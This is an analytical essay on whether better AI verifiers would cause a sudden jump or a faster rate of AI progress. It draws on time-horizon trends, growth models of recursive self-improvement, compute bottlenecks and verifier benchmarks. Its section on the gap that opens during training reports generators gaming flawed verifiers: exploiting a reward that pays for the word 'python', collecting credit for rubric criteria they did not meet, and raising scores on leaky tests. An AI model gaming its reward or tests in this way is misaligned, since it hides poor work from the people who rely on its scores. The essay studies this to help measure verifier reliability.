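The faster rate of progress soon mattered more. Since o1-mini, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, so each year of progress equals 2.3 years at the old rate. The faster trend adds another 0.9 years of lead in about eight months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring models to eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

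### Time horizons and the date of the break

Those hours refer to METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and are scored automatically, so the measure covers the kind of work that RLVR should improve.

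From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The horizon grows to about 3.3 times its length in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to eight times if it doubles every four.

If RLVR had given only a one-time lift, growth should have returned to the old rate after a year or two. It had not by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This favours a lasting change in the growth rate, although AI's own contribution to research may by then have been sustaining the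 faster rate. METR thinks that contribution explains much of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace.

Dating the change has proved harder. The estimates depend on the measure and on how the analyst divides the models.

| Measure | Where the data are split | Speed after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's capabilities index | By date, at April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| Epoch's capabilities index | By type of model, from September 2024 | 2.3 times |
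| METR's time horizon | By date, at October 2024 | 1.4 times |

The two splits by date come from Epoch AI. An April break is five months too early to be explained by the release of the first reasoning models. In another analysis of METR's data, which repeatedly left out a random fifth of the models, the break also typically fell around April, though in some runs it moved back to the start of 2023. Developers may have been training on checkable tasks before they released reasoning models, or something else may have started the acceleration. Even a September break would not isolate the effect of checking, because models began to write out long chains of reasoning and use more computation per answer at about the same time.

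The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR revised its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at an hour. Models crossed this easier range at about the time the trend seemed to speed up, so part of the acceleration may come from the scale.

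At the longest horizons, estimates for single models are too uncertain to show a jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If horizons double every 131 days, Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of trend. But its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could be anywhere from two months behind to more than a year ahead. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%.

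A natural experiment also needs a comparison group, which here means tasks that are not easy to check. If progress had sped up only on checkable tasks, checking would be the likely cause. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that AI is improving quickly almost everywhere and is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check. Either general progress or skills carrying over from checkable tasks could explain this pattern, and we can't tell which by comparing trends for the two groups. Progress on WeirdML has not accelerated, which suggests that easy checking is not enough by itself to speed up progress.

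### Search against a score, and proofs that a computer can check

AlphaEvolve holds the verifier fixed and lets language models search for better programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

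One success was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, 2% fewer than the previous best in this setting, the 49 from Strassen's 1969 algorithm. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. That measure doesn't work here because there had been no progress for 56 years, so any improvement would count as infinitely many years.

Evaluators that scored every attempt without error thus led to many small advances and few large ones. The strength of the generator also mattered. AlphaEvolve did worse with the same evaluators when DeepMind restricted it to a small language model.

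Proof checkers give even clearer evidence that checking alone isn't enough. Mathematicians and programmers have used them for decades, but someone had to write each proof in a formal language first. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Checking a finished proof was already easy in both cases. A stronger generator made the proofs easy to write too, which extended reliable checking to software that previously had only tests. In this case better generators led to better verification, whereas the argument for a jump has better verification coming first.

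In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. A matrix of complex numbers acting on a finite-dimensional space of two or more dimensions always maps some smaller subspace, such as a line, into itself. The problem asks whether the same is true of every bounded linear operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Claude constructed a counterexample, which proves that it is not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

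The checkers make the result certain, but they explain less about how the model found it. A proof checker can confirm that each step is valid without showing whether the steps are getting closer to a result, so it gives no running score like AlphaEvolve's. To find the counterexample, the model had to choose a promising construction, a skill it may well have learned from training on checkable mathematics. If so, easy checking contributed through years of training, and its effect is part of what people call general model strength.

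### How the choice of measure creates jumps

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments, appears to have had one of the fastest rises in scores of 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every environment at its March launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

That run used a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%, below Claude Fable 5.2's 79%. The software around the model therefore accounted for nearly 30 points, enough to change which of the two models was ahead. The standard result is still a very large gain in eight months. But benchmark designers choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero regardless of earlier progress, and there is no earlier trend to measure a jump against.

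A pass-or-fail measure also hid steady progress in the exercise with 12 models. Each model had to reproduce an experiment in which two AI debaters argue about a handwritten digit, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sees only six pixels, which the debaters take turns revealing. A researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

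Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 were correct except for a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. The researcher could list the requirements and see the gradual improvement only because the correct experiment was already known. Nobody can write such a list for an original research idea.

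A finer measure doesn't settle the matter, because AI capability has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is as much progress as going from 80% to 90%, though the scores can still rank models. In the same data, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5 when counted in hours, but about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 when counted in doublings.

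Indexes that combine benchmarks estimate the distances with a model of this kind, where C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a is 1, raising capability from one unit below the difficulty to level with it lifts the score from 27% to 50%. If a is 1.5, the same improvement lifts it from 18% to 50%. The index can correct for such differences only by assuming that every benchmark follows this S-shaped curve. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models more sharply on average, and many test reasoning, at which the newer models are especially good. METR's task set also combines very short tasks with longer ones, and its trend steepens near the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The 2024 acceleration might therefore appear in both measures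 for the same artificial reason.

Forecasters have already run into this problem with newer models. By Anthropic's own index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. But Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model was on trend according to outside estimates of Epoch's index.

Measuring a jump in years reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the result still depends on which curve you extend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing steadily or exponentially. But naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and by that curve it was 11 to 13 years early.

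### What a few cases can establish

The record gives little support to a jump of ten years or more, but it can't rule one out. If the chance of such a jump after checking becomes easy is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Even if q were 45%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no jump in five cases. The real cases count as fewer than five independent ones, because games, RLVR and AlphaEvolve share many methods and all benefited from faster chips.

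They also all relied on programmatic verifiers. A learned verifier for research proposals would make more mistakes, which suggests a smaller effect. But developers have trained models very little on such work, so models might have more unused ability there than they had in mathematics in 2024. As with aircraft before 1919, the size of the jump would depend on how much ability had built up before the obstacle was removed.

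## Growth models: what removing the verification bottleneck would do

If a reliable verifier for research existed and took little time and compute to run, the gain in speed would depend on how much research time goes into checking and on whether faster research leads to still faster research. Economists and forecasters have modeled both, though few of their models include verification as a separate term.

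### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic uses to explain its code-review bottleneck, gives a first estimate. Let v be the share of research time spent on checking, and s the factor by which a verifier speeds checking up. If everything else takes as long as before, research speeds up by:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − v) + v/s)

| Share of time spent on checking (v) | Checking 10 times as fast | Checking 100 times as fast | Instant checking |
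|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

Unless v is very high, it matters far more than s. A lab that spends 40% of its time on checking gains little from making checking more than ten times as fast. At 1.66 times its old speed, a lab would make about eight months of extra progress in a year. At 9.17 times, it would make about eight extra years of progress, and its lead over its old pace would pass AI Impacts' ten-year mark in about fifteen months. This would still be a rate change, because the lead would build up month by month.

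Nobody seems to have measured v in AI research, and the nearest evidence is from programming. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* describes a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Only part of that time was checking, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

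The value of v also depends on what counts as checking. If it means reading code and reviewing results, v may be modest. But running an experiment is also a way to check an idea, and contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. If experiments count as checking, v could be close to 90%, but a verifier would have to predict their results without running them to save that time.

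As AI speeds up other work, v rises. In the earlier code-review example, speeding up everything else raised review's share of the time from 20% to 71%. Making review 100 times as fast would have made the original process 1.25 times as fast, but it would make the new one 3.4 times as fast. A lab therefore gains more from catching up on checking when checking has lagged behind for longer.

The formula leaves out the verifier's use in training, where better verdicts produce a better generator. It also leaves out the feedback from better AI to faster research.

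### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would let the same hardware do more research, but each further improvement would be harder to find.

Their simplest example measures research in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so some physical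 limit would have to intervene.

The returns parameter r summarises this balance. It is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes a fixed multiple of the time of the one before:

time multiple = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the multiple is 1, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3 each takes 37% less time. Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1 because the supply of AI research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

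Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson argue that these figures leave out some improvements, such as better use of trained models and entirely new capabilities, and settle on a rough best guess of 1 to 4. Much of that range comes from their upward adjustments, and the original range for image recognition includes values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out.

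Progress that fizzles out could also be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this improvement roughly comparable to a year of current progress, including today's growth in hardware.

### Where verification would enter

The parameter r has no separate term for verification. A verifier that made every research project twice as fast would halve the time each doubling takes but leave r unchanged. With r = 0.7, progress would still slow over time, though the whole process would run twice as fast. To raise r, the verifier would have to help more as ideas became harder to find, for instance by keeping the share of wasted experiments from growing.

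Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, has a more natural place for it. The model calculates a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/h

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from better AI, h is the rate at which further progress gets harder, and χ is the fraction of the potential gain that survives the development process. Work that fails evaluation or waits too long for human review lowers χ. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they shrink.

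Suppose a/h is 1.5. If half of the potential gain survives (χ = 0.5), R is 0.75 and the improvement loop dies out. If a better verifier raised χ to 0.8, R would be 1.2 and improvement would become self-sustaining. A gradual improvement in verification can therefore move a system across a threshold, as with the feedback coefficient c. But χ can't exceed 1, so even a perfect verifier could at most double R in this example, and it would do less if χ were low partly for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

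Raising R above 1 wouldn't look like a jump. Burtsev shows that the growth rate of the extra progress can't exceed ln(R) divided by the length of a development cycle. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress would take at least 1.9 years to double. Conversely, more money or more researchers could make progress fast without bringing R above 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how far current AI is from a similar threshold. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising.

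The two models can be roughly combined. To reach the threshold, the return would have to rise from 9% to 15%, a factor of 1.67. A perfect verifier would be enough if less than 60% of AI's potential contribution now gets through evaluation. If 80% gets through, a perfect verifier would raise the return only to about 11%. No one has published an estimate of this share, and the 9% is based on people's impressions of their own productivity.

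Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A verifier for AI research alone might make narrow capabilities accelerate while broad ones lag well behind.

### The limit set by computing power

Many economists expect a shortage of compute to slow the loop. Ideas about AI usually need testing on computers, so a million extra AI researchers might end up waiting for the same machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the objection in the form of a standard production function:

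Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. ρ determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is negative, unlimited labour with fixed compute raises Y only to a ceiling. With equal weights and today's levels set to 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Maximum pace of progress, relative to today |
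|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

The objection depends on the choice of ρ. Epoch AI, arguing the sceptics' side, used a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. At that value, a perfect verifier that freed unlimited research labour could speed up software progress by a factor of at most about six, and diminishing returns would then slow it.

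Forethought replies that the manufacturing estimates are a poor guide because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. And research needs experiments, which take less compute as software becomes more efficient. Forethought thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would be unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

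The formula also gives absurd results at extremes. With ρ at −0.4, it implies that modern chips could speed up research by at most six times at an AI company whose only computer is a person with an abacus. The same value of ρ can't hold over such a range, though it might still hold for the first tenfold increase in labour.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). Above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

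Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could replace employees. But when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The price of these experiments had risen faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them.

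Neither result is firm. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because only one ratio had been reported. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the largest runs. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without an obvious slowdown in progress.

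Later modellers have mostly stayed closer to the sceptics. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an elasticity between research tasks of 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83. If the same values applied to compute and labour with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.61 would cap progress at about three times today's pace, and 0.83 would cap it at about 30 times.

A learned verifier could loosen this limit by predicting from small experiments what large ones would show. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carried over, the same hardware could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model includes such a factor, and they note that a fixed value doesn't change whether growth becomes explosive. A one-time improvement in prediction would speed up progress, perhaps a lot, but compute would become the limit again unless the verifier kept getting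 better at predicting larger runs from smaller ones.

### The case for a jump

The growth models describe changes in the rate of progress. A level jump requires a stock of existing ability that can't be used because one component is missing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this an overhang. He argues that people can take a long time to notice an important idea, while the resources it needs keep growing. By the time someone finds the idea, there may be far more compute and data to use it with. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential 1969 book set out the limits of simple ones.

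For verifiers, the unused stock would be good work that models already produce occasionally but can't identify. Such a stock exists for questions with short answers, where Llama 3.3 70B often had a right answer among its 100 attempts even when its first was wrong. No one knows whether models also write excellent research proposals among their many mediocre ones, because finding out would require the missing verifier.

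Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous, draws a similar lesson from human evolution. Humans became enormously more capable within a few million years of splitting from the ancestors of chimpanzees, far faster than earlier evolution would have suggested. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain could do that, a fairly small change to an AI system might also cause a large jump in capability.

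One explanation for the human case is that culture becomes much more valuable as copying becomes more accurate, as experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest. If people copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. The same arithmetic applies to research that builds on its own results. An AI system that made its verifier's errors ten times rarer could carry out projects about ten times as long before a mistake spoiled them. But project length rises smoothly as errors become rarer, so it would jump only if the error rate fell suddenly.

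A jump would be larger if one verifier served many fields. Developers have to build separate test suites and answer keys for each kind of task, whereas a single model could in principle judge a legal brief, a research plan and a marketing campaign. If it became reliable in all of them at about the same time, gains that would otherwise be spread over many years would arrive together. The experiments give only weak support for this. A verifier trained on mathematics helped with physics and programming, but a model trained on a detection game with mathematics got worse at writing.

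In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chief scientist of Redwood Research argues that AI progress could become very fast without a new kind of verifier. Greenblatt considers AI research fairly easy to check. A model can practise by training thousands of small systems, and its partial progress can be measured, unlike a mathematician's progress towards a proof. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with each other. Greenblatt's median expectation is that full automation would bring four or five years of AI progress in a single year. Because hardware would grow much less in that year than in five ordinary years, this would require perhaps eight years' worth of better algorithms.

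Greenblatt thinks the hardest part of AI research to verify is making decisions about very large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. He expects practice on small experiments to help, because skills transfer from easily checked work to other tasks. Patel doubts that this transfer goes far enough to produce, say, a skilled political negotiator. If Greenblatt is right, progress could be very fast, but a new verifier would release less unused ability, because transfer would already have put much of it to use.

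### The case for gradual gains

Paul Christiano answers the evolutionary argument by pointing out that evolution selected for leaving more offspring, and for most of history the beginnings of culture did little to help with that. Once culture did help, it improved quickly from a low base. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so they should adopt each helpful change as it appears, long before it is perfect. Progress could still be rapid, and Ngo notes that Christiano's continuous scenario is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts.

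Developers already use verifiers. Anthropic, for example, uses one to review code, even though it misses many bugs. Each such use reduces the stock of unused ability. Suppose the stock is worth three years of progress at the old rate. One excellent verifier that released all of it within three months would cause a level jump of about three years. A series of mediocre verifiers that released the same amount over six years would make progress 1.5 times as fast for those six years, without a jump.

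This reply assumes that a mediocre verifier is worth using. That is true in code review, where people deal with the errors it misses. It may not be true in a closed loop, because when good attempts are rare, even a fairly low false acceptance rate leaves most of the accepted work bad. A company would have little reason to run such a loop until the rate had fallen a long way. Christiano's argument is therefore weaker for the fully automated research that most concerns forecasters than for work that people still supervise.

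AI may also advance one field at a time. According to Reed, an engineer at the company Mechanize typically spends a week building one training environment to fix one weakness noticed in a leading model. Reed therefore expects AI companies to take over lines of business one after another, since each requires its own data. Greenblatt replies that AI systems now do much of the environment building, which would shorten the process but not remove the need for some source of real results.

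Some of those results take a fixed amount of time. If a medical treatment takes three years to show its effects, a verifier can't learn from them sooner, however many AI researchers work on the problem. Verifiers for mathematics and programming could arrive long before equally good ones for medicine or business strategy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names slow growth in good feedback and evaluation as one reason self-improvement might stall fairly quickly.

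### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, accepts that AI will do much of the work of building AI but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) lists the assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models can keep improving themselves, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, making progress over the next few years closer to linear than exponential. As companies add agents and compute, more of the effort goes into repetition.

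The friction most relevant to verifiers is that automated research is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert writes that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting it without damaging the model's other abilities. Lowering the measured error also often fails to produce a model that people find more useful.

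This is partly an argument for a better verifier. Agents optimise one number because that is what they can check, and a learned verifier that could judge a whole model would remove some of the friction. But Lambert also borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. A verifier would not stop that from happening. In Burtsev's terms, it could raise χ, but h would keep rising too.

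The straight-line forecast has not held up well so far. Seven months after the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate covers only one company and one year, though, and friction might slow progress later.

### Three researchers on what could go wrong

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. They were explaining a hypothetical failure, so their answers are not forecasts.

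John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the answer that came closest to describing the verification bottleneck. He said each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its users run into places where its judgement is worse or where "the models can't check themselves well enough". A model may write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. Schulman suggested that this cycle of excitement and disappointment might repeat more often than people expect. That pattern would make gradual gains more likely, because each model would remove one obstacle and expose the next.

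Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, described a scenario in which a lasting gap between training environments and the real world would leave models extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark and much less useful elsewhere. A verifier that was accurate only on benchmarks would share this weakness. Millidge considers the scenario unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

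Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, thinks the outcome depends on how far today's method, a transformer network plus reinforcement learning, falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip. If the method's limit is low, a better verifier would help models reach that limit sooner but wouldn't raise it.

### Level jump or rate change

The models and arguments disagree less about mathematics than about what a verifier would do.

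| What the verifier does | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| Speeds up checking and changes nothing else | The rate rises once, by at most 1/(1 − v) |
| Releases a large stock of unused ability within months | The level jumps by the size of the stock, then growth returns to its old rate |
| Releases the same stock field by field | The rate is higher for some years, then falls back |
| Raises the surviving share of AI's contribution until R exceeds 1 | The rate keeps rising for as long as R stays above 1, slowly at first |
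| Predicts large experiments from small ones, with fixed skill | The pace and its ceiling rise, but compute can become the limit again |

A level jump requires unused ability to accumulate until a verifier good enough to release it arrives, and the jump is larger if that verifier works in many fields at once. The gradual view requires early, error-prone verifiers to be useful enough that developers use this ability as it accumulates. A lasting acceleration depends on whether each gain in capability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems, and on whether there is enough compute for the extra research. It hardly depends on how much unused ability has accumulated.

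A level jump could also lead to sustained acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues find that the return on capability has been rising as models improve. If it were already close to the 15% threshold, a level jump of only a year or two might push it over, and progress would keep accelerating after the verifier's contribution was used up.

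## What would show that verifiers are becoming cheap and reliable

The growth models don't show whether verifiers will improve quickly in many fields at once or slowly, one field at a time. Six measurements could help distinguish these cases. Most published tests measure only how accurately a verifier judges a fixed set of good and bad work, which leaves out much of what matters in a closed loop.

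### False acceptance at the generator's real success rate

A false acceptance rate means little unless developers also know what share of the generator's attempts are good. To measure both, they can have experts or a slower, more reliable check label a random sample of attempts, then calculate the share that are good and the share of bad ones the verifier accepted. The sample has to come from the generator in use. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still accept the errors its own generator tends to make.

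Well-calibrated scores don't show that a verifier rejects bad work, as *E-valuator* (2025) explains. Calibration means that a score matches the share of work that is good, so 90% of the work scored 0.9 is good. If 90% of all the work is good, a verifier could give everything 0.9 and be perfectly calibrated while accepting every bad piece.

Two verifiers with almost the same benchmark score can also differ greatly in value. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write programmatic verifiers for 222 tasks that AI agents perform, then ran them on hidden good and bad solutions. The score is the percentage of good solutions accepted minus the percentage of bad ones accepted. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9. The last three columns of the table below apply the precision formula to their measured error rates.

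| Verifier's author | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Precision if 50% of attempts are good | If 10% are good | If 1% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 16.8% | 81% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 4.0% | 93% | 61% | 13% |

According to *Odds Law* (2026), a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that a piece of work is good by the rate at which it accepts good work divided by the rate at which it accepts bad work. That ratio is about 4 for Kimi K3 and 14 for GPT-5.6-sol. If 1% of attempts were good and people rechecked everything the verifier accepted, they would check about 25 pieces for each good one with Kimi K3's verifiers and eight with GPT-5.6-sol's.

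Making more attempts doesn't remove the difference. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, for up to N attempts, ends with a correct result with probability:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the share of attempts the verifier accepts, and a is the share that are both good and accepted. At a 1% success rate, ten attempts give 3.4% with Kimi K3's error rates and 4.7% with GPT-5.6-sol's. With 100 attempts, they give 4.0% and 12.4%, close to the precision limits in the table.

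In training, false acceptances and false rejections could be closer to equally harmful. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when errors are random, the speed of learning depends on the same difference that the benchmark uses as its score. Even then, false acceptances do somewhat more harm. In one programming experiment with a difference of 30 points, the trained model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

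The table's averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless query. A loop would learn nothing from such tasks, but could do well on others.

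The trained checker that Nie and colleagues tested on research-level mathematics still accepted 38% of bad proofs. Unsupervised research loops would be much more plausible if a checker accepted only about 0.1% of the generator's own errors in work without an answer key. Reaching that rate in several fields within a year or two would favour a sudden jump in capability, whereas a rate that halved every year would favour gradual progress.

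### Agreement with experts

When there is no answer key, the natural test is whether a verifier agrees with an expert as often as two experts agree with each other. The experts should judge the same work independently, and the sample should include close calls, because leaving those out raises both rates of agreement. In TASTE, the best model matched experts' preferences between research proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

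*SoundnessBench* tests a related judgement with 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Chen and colleagues report that twelve frontier models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals.

Agreement looks better on narrow criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked two specialists in rubric data to review 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on medical replies, and neither found an error. But a sample of 50 without errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The reviewers also checked verdicts Claude had already given instead of reaching their own independently, which makes agreement more likely.

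A verifier that agreed with experts as often as they agree with one another could do some of their work. It wouldn't necessarily judge better than they do, since it might have learned their shared mistakes. Forecasts should change more if a verifier predicted the results of later experiments better than experts did, using only information available beforehand.

### The gap that opens during training

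As a generator is trained against a verifier, overoptimisation can make the verifier's score rise faster than the true quality of the generator's work, and the gap can widen as training continues. To track this gap, developers need to check the generator's newest work at regular intervals, using a measure that is independent of the verifier and on the same scale as its score.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a training run with majority-vote rewards in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another experiment, a weak judge used rubrics to score medical replies. During training, the generator received credit for new criteria, and the share of these that it had not met grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, there was no such trend. Even so, judges who compared the replies without a rubric preferred the untrained model's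 on 78% of prompts, so the rubric was also at fault.

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how wide the gap between training score and actual accuracy will become. In arithmetic experiments, a verifier that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced the generator's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The generator didn't learn to exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time. The gap can also grow without accuracy falling. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training with a flawed set of programming tests raised the training score by 8.4 points and accuracy on separate tests by 0.2. It recommends checking where errors persist on particular tasks, as well as the average error rate.

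A long training run in a field without an answer key would be evidence that a verifier is reliable if experts' ratings of the output kept rising with the verifier's score. The same result would have to hold for several kinds of generator. Of the 46 training studies in *Checking the Checkers*, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Generators stronger than the verifier

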